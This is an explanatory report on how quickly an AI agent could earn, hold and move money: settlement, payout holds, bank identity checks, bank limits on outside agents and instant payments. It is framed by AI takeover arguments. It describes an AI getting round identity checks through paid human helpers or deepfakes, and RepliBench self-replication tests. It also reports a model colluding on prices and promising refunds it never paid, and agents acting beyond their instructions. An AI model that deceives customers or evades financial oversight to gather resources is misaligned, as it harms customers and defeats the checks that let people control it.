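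Before settlement, the trade goes to a clearing house called NSCC, which belongs to DTCC, a company owned by the financial industry. NSCC buys from one broker and sells to the other, so each still gets what it is owed if the other fails. It also nets brokers' trades, much as banks net payments, so each broker delivers or receives only the difference in each company's shares and pays or receives a single sum.

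On the next business day, DTC, another part of DTCC, moves the shares on its books, and the brokers' banks pay or receive the net sums through the Federal Reserve. The seller's broker then lets the customer withdraw the cash. This timetable, called T+1 (the trade date plus one business day), replaced T+2 in the United States on May 28, 2024.

Europe is slower for now. The European Parliament's *Securities settlement in the EU and central securities depositories (CSDs)* (2025) summarizes a law that will require trades on exchanges and similar venues to settle within one business day. A&O Shearman's *Regulation to shorten settlement cycle to T+1 published in OJ* (2025) gives the start date as October 11, 2027, and the United Kingdom has chosen the same day. According to the law's text, as published by the Council of the EU, a shorter cycle will reduce the risk that one side fails to pay and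 free up capital that firms now set aside against that risk.

### A Friday sale before a holiday

Suppose the agent sells at 3 p.m. Eastern on Friday, January 15, 2027. Monday is Martin Luther King Jr. Day, when US exchanges and the Federal Reserve close, so the trade settles on Tuesday. If the broker starts sending withdrawals at 9 a.m., the earliest the cash can leave is 90 hours after the sale. Some brokers might delay the withdrawal until later that day, because they usually receive the clearing house's money only in the afternoon.

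A wire sent at 9 a.m. on Tuesday would probably arrive that morning. Same-day ACH would settle at 1 p.m., 94 hours after the sale. Ordinary ACH would settle at 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday, 113.5 hours after the sale. An instant payment would take seconds, but it couldn't start before Tuesday either.

The same sale on an ordinary Tuesday afternoon would produce cash at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, 18 hours later. Faster thinking helps most when it moves the sale to an earlier trading day. If the agent had sold on Thursday, January 14, the money could have left on Friday morning, four days sooner.

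### Trading at night and settling on a blockchain

US markets are now open for much longer. According to DTCC (2026), NSCC has cleared trades from Sunday at 8 p.m. to Friday at 8 p.m. since June 29, and guarantees overnight trades immediately. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange, were due to add a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. on December 6, 2026. This would bring trading to 23 hours a day, though the exchanges still close for weekends and holidays, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

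The new hours let a trader fix a price sooner, but they don't speed up payment. A trade on Monday night belongs to Tuesday's session, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). Shares sold at 10 p.m. on Monday therefore settle on Wednesday, the same day as shares sold at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Large sales would also be harder at night. Overnight trading through brokerages and investment banks made up 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, and the exchanges reject overnight orders priced more than 20% away from reference prices from earlier in the day.

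Tokenized shares, which are blockchain records that represent ordinary shares, could shorten the wait itself. In a July trial, more than 30 firms used them in real trades, including sales of shares against payment (DTCC, 2026). DTCC's *Live Production Trades* calls the method atomic settlement, in which the shares and the money change hands together or not at all. DTCC opened its tokenization service in October with 20 participants, including Citi, JP Morgan and State Street, according to Global Custodian's *DTCC launches tokenisation service for DTC-custodied securities*.

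Tokenized shares don't always settle faster, however. Ledger Insights reports that tokenized shares traded on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange will settle through DTC's conventional system, though their owners can later trade them on a blockchain, probably for stablecoins. Immediate settlement also reduces the benefit of netting, because a buyer needs the full price of each purchase at the time of the trade.

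OKXICE, a joint venture between the New York Stock Exchange's owner and the crypto exchange OKX, plans to go further by letting customers trade tokenized shares for stablecoins at any hour (Grigera Naón, *NYSE owner and crypto exchange OKX seek SEC clearance*, 2026). *NYSE Affiliate to Launch 24/7 Tokenized Stock Trading This Month* (Dow Jones, 2026) gives November 23 as the starting date, with more than 70 assets open to eligible US customers. On a platform like this, the holiday weekend wouldn't delay a seller who could spend stablecoins directly, but one who needed dollars in a bank would still have to convert them.

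### Borrowing before the sale settles

One way around the wait is to reinvest unsettled money. In a cash account, which doesn't allow borrowing, the broker usually lets the agent spend Friday's proceeds on other shares immediately. But if the agent sells those shares before the first sale settles on Tuesday, it breaks the rules on unsettled funds. After several violations, the broker typically restricts the account to settled cash for 90 days. The money also stays with the broker, so the agent can't use it to pay for servers.

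The other is a margin loan, which uses shares as collateral. Under Federal Reserve rules, an owner of $100,000 in eligible shares can generally borrow up to $50,000 and withdraw it. If the agent asked at noon on Friday, the broker might wire the money that afternoon. At 10% interest, four days of borrowing would cost about $55. But the broker must approve the account for margin in advance, and many brokers stop sending same-day wires during the afternoon, so an agent that asked too late would still wait until Tuesday.

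An agent could also keep the shares and the loan, but then a fall in price could force a sale. US rules require the owner's equity to stay at or above 25% of the shares' value. With a $50,000 loan, the account reaches that minimum when

(value − $50,000) ÷ value = 25%

which gives a value of about $66,700. A one-third fall in price would get it there, and brokers often set stricter limits. They can sell the shares without waiting for the customer to respond.

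### Payouts to new sellers

Many customers pay by card. If a buyer disputes a charge after the seller has disappeared, the payment processor may have to cover the refund, so processors hold new sellers' money for longer. Freelance sites also give clients time to check the work before releasing payment, and app stores pay monthly.

| Source of income | Usual wait before the seller can withdraw the money |
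|---|---|
| Stripe, a card processor: first payout | 7–14 days after the first payment |
| Stripe: established US seller | 2 business days |
| PayPal: new seller, if PayPal places a hold | Up to 21 days |
| Upwork, a freelance site: hourly work | 10 days after the billing week ends |
| Upwork: fixed-price work | Up to 14 days for the client's review, then 5 days |
| Fiverr, a freelance site | 14 days after the order is complete, or 7 for top-rated sellers |
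| Google Play | Around the 15th of the next month |
| Apple's App Store | Up to 45 days after the end of Apple's fiscal month |

These waits would slow an AI that reinvested everything it earned. In the earlier example, AI copies earn enough in three days to double their servers. If each payout took 14 more days, the servers would double once in 30 days instead of ten times. The delay is longest at the start, because a seller with a good record can move to Stripe's two-day schedule, pay for instant payouts or borrow against future sales. An AI running an established shop would have those options from the first day, but one opening a new shop would first need to build a good record.

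Even a seller with a track record can have its money held. Processors watch for sudden changes, and a shop whose sales jump from $500 a week to $50,000 looks much like a fraud. A processor may keep back part of the money as a reserve against refunds, so very fast growth can delay the payout.

### What AI agents have earned

Tests of AI agents in business have produced far less money than arguments about AI takeover assume. In the 2026 Bottleneck Labs experiment, seven leading models earned nothing in 72 hours. However, payout terms made it hard to receive cash in that time. A model that opened a new Stripe account and made a card sale in its first hour would normally have received its first payout days after the experiment ended.

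Models do better when they have more time and a simpler business. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, up from about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 colluded on prices and promised customers refunds that it never paid. Real customers would have disputed those charges, and a payment processor might have frozen the account. Models have improved a lot since February, so the best could probably now make well over $8,000 in the simulation.

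Making a profit from real customers was harder. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, partly because Claude gave discounts too readily and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. By December 2025, with newer models and better tools for tracking costs, the shop had mostly stopped losing money. The shop had a friendly landlord and a building full of curious customers, advantages that a new business elsewhere would lack.

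In October and November 2025, Nof1, a company that studies AI trading, gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives in a real market, with the same market data and instructions. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max was up 22% and DeepSeek's model was up 5%. The other four had lost between 30% and 63%, with GPT-5 losing the most. The six accounts together had lost more than a quarter of their value. One short run with borrowed money isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so the result is weak evidence of Qwen's ability and even weaker evidence of how models released a year later would do.

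Even if Qwen repeated its 22% gain every two and a half weeks without fail, it would take about a year and a half to turn $10,000 into $5 million, enough to pay for a room full of servers.

### How large a trading profit can get

A much better trader would get there sooner, but its own orders would start to work against it. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers and has to pay more for the rest. Researchers have found that, in many markets, the price moves roughly with the square root of the order's size:

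extra cost ≈ daily price movement × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose an AI correctly works out that a company's shares are worth 1% more than their price. About $100 million of the shares trade each day, and the price typically moves 2% a day. Assume the price soon rises to the full value and the AI can then sell without moving it.

| Amount bought | Extra cost of buying | Profit |
|---|---|---|
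| $10,000 | 0.02% | $98 |
| $1 million | 0.2% | $8,000 |
| $11.1 million | 0.67% | $37,000 |
| $25 million | 1% | $0 |

The AI can make at most about $37,000 from this insight, and it needs $11.1 million in cash and loans to do so. Earning $5 million would take 135 such trades. An AI with $11.1 million could make them one after another, or many at once if it had more. With only $10,000, the same 135 trades would earn about $13,000, or somewhat more if it reinvested the profits. An insight worth 10% would help far more than one worth 1%, but such insights are rarer, and other traders are looking for them too.

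Market size has also limited the most successful human traders. Renaissance Technologies, a firm that trades using mathematical models, has long kept its Medallion fund to roughly $10 billion by paying out profits. According to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, Medallion's returns averaged about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, which would be $6.6 billion a year on $10 billion. Market size therefore wouldn't stop an AI inside a large fund from making enough to buy a great many servers. An AI that began with a few thousand dollars would first have to build up the capital or borrow it.

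## Who can open an account, and whether an AI agent may use one

Banks open accounts for people and for legal entities such as companies, and an AI system is neither. It can hold a crypto wallet in its own right. But to keep money in a bank, such as $10,000 it earned on a freelance site, it has to use an account in the name of a real person or company, with or without the owner's knowledge, or pose as someone who doesn't exist.

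### What a bank has to find out

Before a US bank opens a personal account, it must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, which for most Americans is a Social Security number. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, either from documents such as a passport or by comparing the details with credit records and other databases. It screens the name against sanctions lists. It also has to understand what the customer wants the account for, so that it can recognize unusual payments later. Bankers call these checks "know your customer", or KYC.

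For a company, the bank needs most of the same facts about the business and the people behind it. These people include its beneficial owners, who ultimately own or control the company, even if through other companies.

| What the bank must learn | Personal account | Company account |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, date of birth, official number | Registered name, tax number, proof that the company exists |
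| Address | Home | Place of business |
| Beneficial owners | Usually just the customer | Everyone with 25% or more, plus one person who runs the company |
| Purpose | A few questions about income and use | What the company sells, to whom, and what payments it expects |
| Sanctions screening | The customer | The company and its owners, and often its directors |

Ownership can pass through several layers. Suppose Ana owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the company that wants an account. Ana's share of that company is

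0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

so the bank must identify Ana. At most four people can own 25% or more of the same company, and sometimes nobody does. The bank must still identify someone who runs it, such as the chief executive. A company in which an AI made every decision would therefore still need at least one human being to pass the bank's checks.

That person need not make the decisions. If an AI persuades or pays someone to open an account and then tells them what to do with it, the name, address and passport on the application are real. Identity checks work much better against invented people than against real people who have agreed to help, which is why Karnofsky's argument relies heavily on human allies.

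### Minutes for a person, weeks for a company

Many app-based banks open a personal account within minutes when their software can match the applicant's details. Applications that a person must review take longer. European Union law requires a bank to open or refuse a basic personal account within ten business days of receiving a complete application.

Companies usually wait longer. In a 2017 survey by Thomson Reuters, banks said that taking on a new client took 26 days on average, and corporate customers put the figure at 32. Those numbers are old, and they mostly describe larger companies. Online providers now approve a simple company with one owner in anything from minutes to a few days. But slow openings remain common for bigger firms. In a 2025 survey by Fenergo, 70% of financial institutions said they had lost clients in the past year because of slow onboarding, up from 48% in 2023.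 (Fenergo sells software that speeds up onboarding, so it has a reason to publicize the problem.)

A company is harder to check than a person, who typically has one passport and one home. It may have owners in three countries, each with its own register, and some of those registers are out of date. Bank staff have to trace each layer of ownership, confirm that the applicant is authorized to act for the company, and judge whether the payments it expects make sense for its business. A shop that expects to receive $2 million a month from abroad will get more questions than one that expects $20,000 from local customers. If a document is missing, staff have to contact the applicant again.

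Some of this delay comes from the customer, so an AI's speed would help more here than with most bank delays. Suppose an application takes 26 days, and the bank asks four questions that the company takes two days each to answer. An AI that answered in seconds would save eight days, or 31% of the total, but would still wait 18 days for the bank.

### Company registers in the United States, Britain and Europe

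A bank can check a company's answers more easily if the government already has a record of the company's owners. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, about 32 million companies were due to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report. The exemption didn't change what banks must ask, but it left them without a federal record of a domestic company's owners to compare with the answers.

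Britain, by contrast, has tightened its checks. Companies House, the UK company register, long accepted most of what applicants wrote, and the register came to include fictitious directors. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and the people who control new companies have had to verify their identity. Existing directors had a year to comply. An AI trying to set up a British company therefore has to get past an identity check before it can apply for a bank account in the company's name.

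The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from July 10, 2027. It will replace national rules on customer checks with a single set, including a common 25% threshold for identifying a company's owners, which the European Commission can lower to 15% for riskier kinds of company. The common threshold will make it easier for a bank in Spain to identify an owner in Estonia, but bank staff will still have to review the documents.

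### False identities and tests of AI models

Banks that open accounts online often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. Generative AI can produce both. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. According to its analysis, criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently made with generative AI, then used those accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of fraud. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in April 2025 that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years.

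This is evidence that AI-made identities can sometimes pass real banks' checks. But people ran those frauds and used AI to produce the pictures. An AI acting alone would have to manage the whole application, including answering any questions that came up.

*RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 test of whether AI models can copy themselves, has 20 groups of tasks, including getting money and computing power. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups. Weak points included passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

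By December 2025, the institute had reported that models' success rate on its simplified replication tasks, which included passing identity checks to reach financial services, rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. That average covers several skills, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in identity checks. The institute thought models would struggle to complete the full sequence in the real world without anyone noticing, but models have become far more capable since then.

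Banks can also improve their identity checks by using software that reads the chip in a passport and confirms that a government signed the data on it. Image generators cannot produce that signature. A stolen passport still has a valid chip, so the bank must also check that the applicant is the passport's owner. New accounts tend to have low limits, which is one reason criminals use networks of accounts.

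### Outside agents log in to customers' accounts

An agent that works for a real customer can skip these checks, because the customer passed them years ago. This became a practical problem for US banks in the fall of 2026. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September. Users could let Muse see their balances, transactions and investments through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to apps, as Hong reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). Some customers also gave agents their usernames and passwords, which let the agents go beyond viewing accounts and try anything the customer could do on the bank's website.

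Over the next few weeks, several of the largest US financial firms said that they would not accept this. On October 13, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank wouldn't let just any outside agent in, because the risk to clients and to JPMorgan was too great. A spokesperson said that the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's login details. On October 14, Rick Wurster, the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said that Schwab was turning away agents that tried to log in as clients. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) names Muse, Instinct and OpenAI's Dots among the agents entering consumer finance. Citigroup and Bank of America set out similar limits the same week.

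| Firm | What it refuses to outside agents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Logging in with a customer's password | Data sharing that the customer authorizes, through open banking providers |
| Citigroup | Logging in, or making transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Bank of America | Moving money out without a person's approval | Reading balances through authorized connections |
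| Charles Schwab | Logging in as a client, or moving money | Reading balances and research through a connection that Schwab controls |

Open banking providers such as Plaid pass account data to other companies with the customer's permission, as they have done for budgeting apps for years. Schwab is building its own version with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In its first trial, traders can connect one AI model, but the model can't move client funds and Schwab controls how traders verify their identity, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*.

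Morgan Stanley had also started blocking outside agents, Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026), an Axios story based largely on unnamed sources. Those sources said major banks had detected unauthorized agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had let the agent in, but some agents had phoned call centers or seemed to act independently of their instructions. A bank executive told Mills it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent or the agent had gained access on its own.

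The claim about independent action needs some caution. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* says Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. A bank that can't see a customer's instructions also can't easily tell whether an agent exceeded them. An agent that moves $5,000 to a savings account may be malfunctioning, or its owner may have told it to find a better interest rate.

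InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives Wurster's figure for known attempts by AI agents at Schwab as dozens a week, not yet hundreds. Wurster took the low number as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their finances. That may be right, but Schwab can count only the agents it detects, and it could miss those that behave enough like a person at a keyboard.

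InternetUA also notes that the restrictions apply for now to outside agents that retail customers use. If a company puts an AI in charge of its own treasury software, its bank receives the same payment files over the same connection as before. The October rules therefore do little to restrict an AI inside an established firm.

### Security, liability and cheap deposits

The firms most often cite loss of control as their reason. A bank can choose, test and switch off its own software, but it can't do this with an agent that a customer brings in from another company. Dimon said there might be thousands of such agents. Wurster objected to agents that use a client's login and run inside Schwab's systems beyond its control, but said AI itself was not the problem.

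The firms also don't know who would pay for a mistake. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a $400 bill and it sends $4,000 to the wrong company. The customer might blame the developer, the developer might blame the bank for accepting the payment, and the bank might point out that the agent used the right password. No US federal law fully settles how developers, the companies that deploy agents and their users should divide such losses, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Dimon said that customers who let an outside agent into their account must take responsibility for doing so. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had told a House committee in September that AI developers should not get immunity and should answer for their products.

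Existing law only partly settles who bears the loss if an AI agent makes a transfer the customer didn't want. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a customer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card or password generally loses at most $50 to unauthorized transfers. But a transfer isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization. Software is neither, so a dispute might depend on whether giving a password to Muse, Meta's AI, counts as giving it to Meta. Regulation E doesn't protect companies' accounts. A company usually bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on.

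Bank of America said it would keep its limits on AI agents while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). It wants a person to approve money leaving an account. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the bank is drafting the liability rules with agent developers. By late November, major banks were warning customers that they might have to pay for their agents' mistakes, according to Michelle's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

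The banks also had a financial motive. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that is about $10 a year compared with at least $330. Most people don't bother to move their money, but an agent could do it automatically. Albu reports calculations by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. By the same calculations, paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

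Opinions differ on how likely AI agents are to cause mass withdrawals from banks. Charles Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, called the fear completely overblown, since customers can already switch to a better rate online in a few minutes. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by agents unlikely any time soon. Still, a bank has a reason to block even a safe agent if it would move low-interest deposits elsewhere. JPMorgan is building its own service, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle money.

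This makes the bans weaker evidence of danger than they first appear. The security concern is still real, and people with no deposits to protect share it. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. Some officials think the law needs to be clearer about how a customer authorizes an autonomous system to pay.

In November JPMorgan extended its policy to credit cards, blocking agents from shopping with a card that a customer has given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). An agent with a card number can buy from millions of shops without using the bank's website, so a login ban alone would not have prevented these purchases.

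The banks may struggle to keep these limits. PYMNTS found that 37% of the heaviest AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a compromise.

### Accounts and cards made for agents

Other companies are designing payment services for agents from the start. Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, introduced Account for Agent for businesses in September 2026. The service checks the agent's identity, monitors its activity in real time and lets the business intervene, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Agents can pay each other as little as a millionth of a dollar.

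Ant also promises to cover all losses when someone tricks an agent with a malicious prompt, or when the agent misreads an instruction. For Ant's customers, at least, that answers much of the question US banks left open. The promise doesn't obviously cover an agent that understands its instructions and steals anyway. Such a guarantee gives a company a strong reason to watch its agents closely, because every error it misses costs it money.

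The Singapore government's voluntary framework of January 2026 gives general advice on AI agents. It recommends limiting what an agent can access, keeping people accountable for it, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. A company could follow this advice and still let an agent make small payments alone, requiring approval only for large ones.

The German online bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong reports that customers can ask these models to analyze a portfolio or prepare a trade but must approve each trade themselves, and that the models can't make payments or withdraw money.

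Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for agent purchases in April 2025. Both systems replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict. The customer confirms their identity to the bank and sets limits for the agent. The network then issues a token for that agent, and the bank can see when an agent is making a purchase. Because the token works only for that agent and within those limits, it is much less useful to a thief than an ordinary card number, which may work at thousands of shops.

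Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to prove what a customer asked an agent to buy. The customer signs an electronic mandate, for example to buy running shoes for no more than $120. When the agent finds a pair, a second mandate records the exact items and price. If the agent tries to spend $1,200 instead, the payment won't match the customer's instructions. A $119 pair that the customer dislikes would still be an authorized purchase, and the customer would probably have to return the shoes in the usual way.

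Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are developing Poppy, a standard way for a personal agent to identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Hong reports that Meta pointed to Poppy when asked what would happen to Muse if more banks shut it out. A standard like this would help banks admit agents that identify themselves, but banks would still have to detect agents that pretend to be people.

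Stablecoin schemes such as x402 give agents more independence, because an agent can use them without a bank account. In February 2026, Coinbase introduced wallets for agents that let the owner cap spending. Banks are also trying blockchain payments by agents. Hyundai's credit card company has reported success in tests with Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain business, according to PYMNTS's *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan Test AI Agents’ Payments Abilities* (2026). JPMorgan is helping to build payments for AI agents while keeping other companies' agents out of its customers' accounts.

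## How fast money moves inside a country: instant payments and the bank runs of 2023

An AI agent with access to a bank account can usually send money as fast as the account's owner can. Within one country, that may take a few seconds. Very large sums can also leave a bank quickly, as when customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023.

### A FedNow payment step by step

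Suppose the Ohio company pays its Texas supplier $50,000 over FedNow at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The payment goes through six steps:

1. The company's bank checks the order and sends a payment message to FedNow.
2. FedNow checks the message and passes its contents to the supplier's bank.
3. The supplier's bank confirms that it holds the supplier's account and agrees to take the payment.
4. FedNow subtracts $50,000 from the balance of the company's bank at the Federal Reserve and adds it to the balance of the supplier's bank.
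5. FedNow notifies both banks that the payment has settled.
6. The supplier's bank credits the supplier, who can then spend the money.

The third step is meant to reduce misdirected payments, according to the Wisconsin Bankers Association's *Executive Letter*. If the clerk mistypes the account number, the supplier's bank can refuse the payment before any money moves. That matters because the payment becomes final at the fourth step. Fedwire has no equivalent of the third step, so a wire to a wrong account number settles first and the banks deal with the error afterwards.

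The Federal Reserve Board's *Service Details on Federal Reserve Actions To Support Interbank Settlement* (2020) describes FedNow as a gross settlement service with clearing built in. Clearing and settlement therefore happen within the same few seconds, while on ACH they can be hours or days apart.

FedNow opened in July 2023 and is still small. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) reports 8.4 million payments in 2025, worth $853 billion, an average of about $101,000 each. In 2024 there were 1.5 million payments worth $38 billion. The total value for 2025 is about a fifth of what Fedwire carried on an average day in late 2022.

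### RTP, Europe, Brazil and India

FedNow's American competitor, RTP, has run since 2017 and belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. RTP's members pay in advance into a joint account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and RTP adjusts each bank's share with every payment. RTP carries far more payments than FedNow, most of them much smaller. The payment technology company Fiserv (2026) reports that RTP carried 125 million payments worth $405 billion in the last quarter of 2025, about $3,000 each. FedNow carried 2.5 million payments worth $252 billion in the same quarter.

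Many US banks still offer neither service. The Richmond Fed (2026) counts 1,725 banks and credit unions on FedNow, about one in five nationwide, and 1,193 on RTP. RTP's members hold a larger share of the country's checking deposits because more of the biggest banks have joined. Some members let customers receive instant payments but not send them. In PYMNTS's *FedNow Head Watches Banks Race to Catch Nonbanks as Growth Surges*, the head of FedNow urges banks to offer sending too. An AI with an account at a receive-only bank would have to send money by wire or ACH.

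Other places have made instant payments close to universal. European Union law requires banks to deliver instant euro payments within ten seconds. Banks in the euro area have had to receive them since January 2025 and let customers send them since October 2025. Banks in the other EU countries must follow during 2027. To make this time limit workable, the law requires banks to check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant payment.

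Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in 2020 and required every large bank to join. A bank-owned company has run India's equivalent, UPI, since 2016. In 2024 Pix carried about 63 billion payments, averaging roughly R$415 (about $75), and UPI carried about 172 billion, averaging roughly ₹1,400 (about $17).

| System | Largest payment the network allows | How the banks settle |
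|---|---|---|
| FedNow | $10 million | One payment at a time, in accounts at the Federal Reserve |
| RTP | $10 million | One payment at a time, from a joint account funded in advance |
| European instant transfers | No general limit since October 2025; previously €100,000 | One payment at a time, from central bank money or funds set aside in advance |
| Pix | No general limit; banks set their own | One payment at a time, in accounts at the central bank |
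| UPI | ₹100,000 a day for most payments between people (about $1,000), more for some purchases | Net, in several batches a day |

UPI gives the recipient spendable money in seconds because the recipient's bank in effect advances it until the banks settle in the next batch. Slow settlement between banks therefore doesn't always delay customers' payments, as long as the banks trust one another to pay a few hours later.

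### The network's limit and the customer's limit

Each bank can set its customers' limits below FedNow's $10 million maximum, as Federal Reserve Financial Services told members when it raised the maximum in November 2025. Banks have good reasons to do so, because they can't reverse a fraudulent instant payment and must have the money ready at any hour, even when few staff are working. The same bank might let a manufacturer that has paid suppliers for ten years send $5 million, but let a shop that opened its account last week send only $5,000.

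Caps on an account's running total also matter, because a customer limited to $100,000 per payment could otherwise send $1 million in ten payments within a minute or two. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) calls these caps account activity thresholds. An AI could split a payment especially easily, because writing ten orders takes it hardly longer than writing one.

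The higher network limit hasn't yet increased the amount of money moving over FedNow. The service carried $307 billion in the third quarter of 2025, before the increase. In the second quarter of 2026 it carried $275 billion, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow* (2026). The number of payments doubled to 5 million over that period, so the average payment fell from about $123,000 to $55,000. Banks' own limits may explain part of this. It's also likely that companies with millions to send could already use Fedwire.

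Some countries have rules that limit how much customers can send by instant payment. In Brazil, for example, individuals can normally send at most R$1,000 (under $200) by Pix between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless they have asked their bank for a higher limit.

### When Fedwire is open

A US company will usually send sums above $10 million by wire. Fedwire's 22-hour business day ends at 7 p.m. Eastern, but the last 15 minutes are reserved for banks' own transfers to each other, so customers' payments must arrive by 6:45 p.m. Most banks stop taking customers' wire orders earlier, often in the late afternoon.

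The longest regular gap is 50 hours, from 7 p.m. on Friday to 9 p.m. on Sunday. The Sunday service planned for 2028 or 2029 would cut it to 26 hours if it keeps the same 22-hour pattern. Until then, a company that decides on Friday night to move $50 million must wait until Sunday night at the earliest, or split the sum into smaller payments over FedNow if its bank allows that.

### $42 billion in a day

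Bank runs show roughly how much money can leave a bank in a day. In a run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. US deposit insurance generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so people and companies with more than that have the most to lose.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. The Federal Reserve Board's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of the failure, says that depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday and that management expected another $100 billion to leave on Friday. Together, these withdrawals would have amounted to about four-fifths of the bank's deposits. The figure usually given for Thursday is $42 billion, which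 the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon* describes as the amount depositors tried to withdraw.

If customers had spread Thursday's withdrawals from SVB evenly over ten hours, more than $1 million would have left every second. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days in September 2008. SVB lost deposits about 25 times as fast, although it was smaller.

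| | Washington Mutual, 2008 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | $16.7 billion | About $42 billion |
| Time | About ten days | One day |
| Share of deposits | About 9% | About 24% |
| Typical customers | Households | Start-ups and investment funds |

Online banking only partly explains the speed of the run on SVB. Companies were already wiring money out during the 1984 run on Continental Illinois in Chicago. SVB's customers also held much larger sums than Washington Mutual's, and many of them knew one another or shared the same investors.

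*Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC, 2026), a staff study from the agency that insures US deposits, draws on records of individual accounts and wires at three banks that failed in spring 2023: SVB, Signature and First Republic. SVB and Signature each lost half their deposits between March 9 and 14, and First Republic lost 47%, according to Banking Dive, a trade news site. At SVB, 74% of depositors with at least $49 million in the bank joined the run.

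PCBB's *What the FDIC’s New Deposit Run Study Reveals for CFIs* (2026) puts SVB's net loss of deposits at $89.9 billion, of which 87%, or about $78 billion, left by wire. American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023* reports that fully insured retail customers mostly left their money where it was, and that their balances grew at some of the banks.

### How the New York Fed traced the runs

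*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) looks for runs across the whole banking system, whereas the FDIC's researchers studied only banks that failed. The three economists, from the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond, used confidential Fedwire records that show each payment's time, amount, and sending and receiving banks, but don't identify the customers.

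A large outflow may be normal for one bank and alarming for another, so the economists compared each bank with its own past:

score = (net payments received that day − the bank's usual net payments) ÷ their usual day-to-day variation

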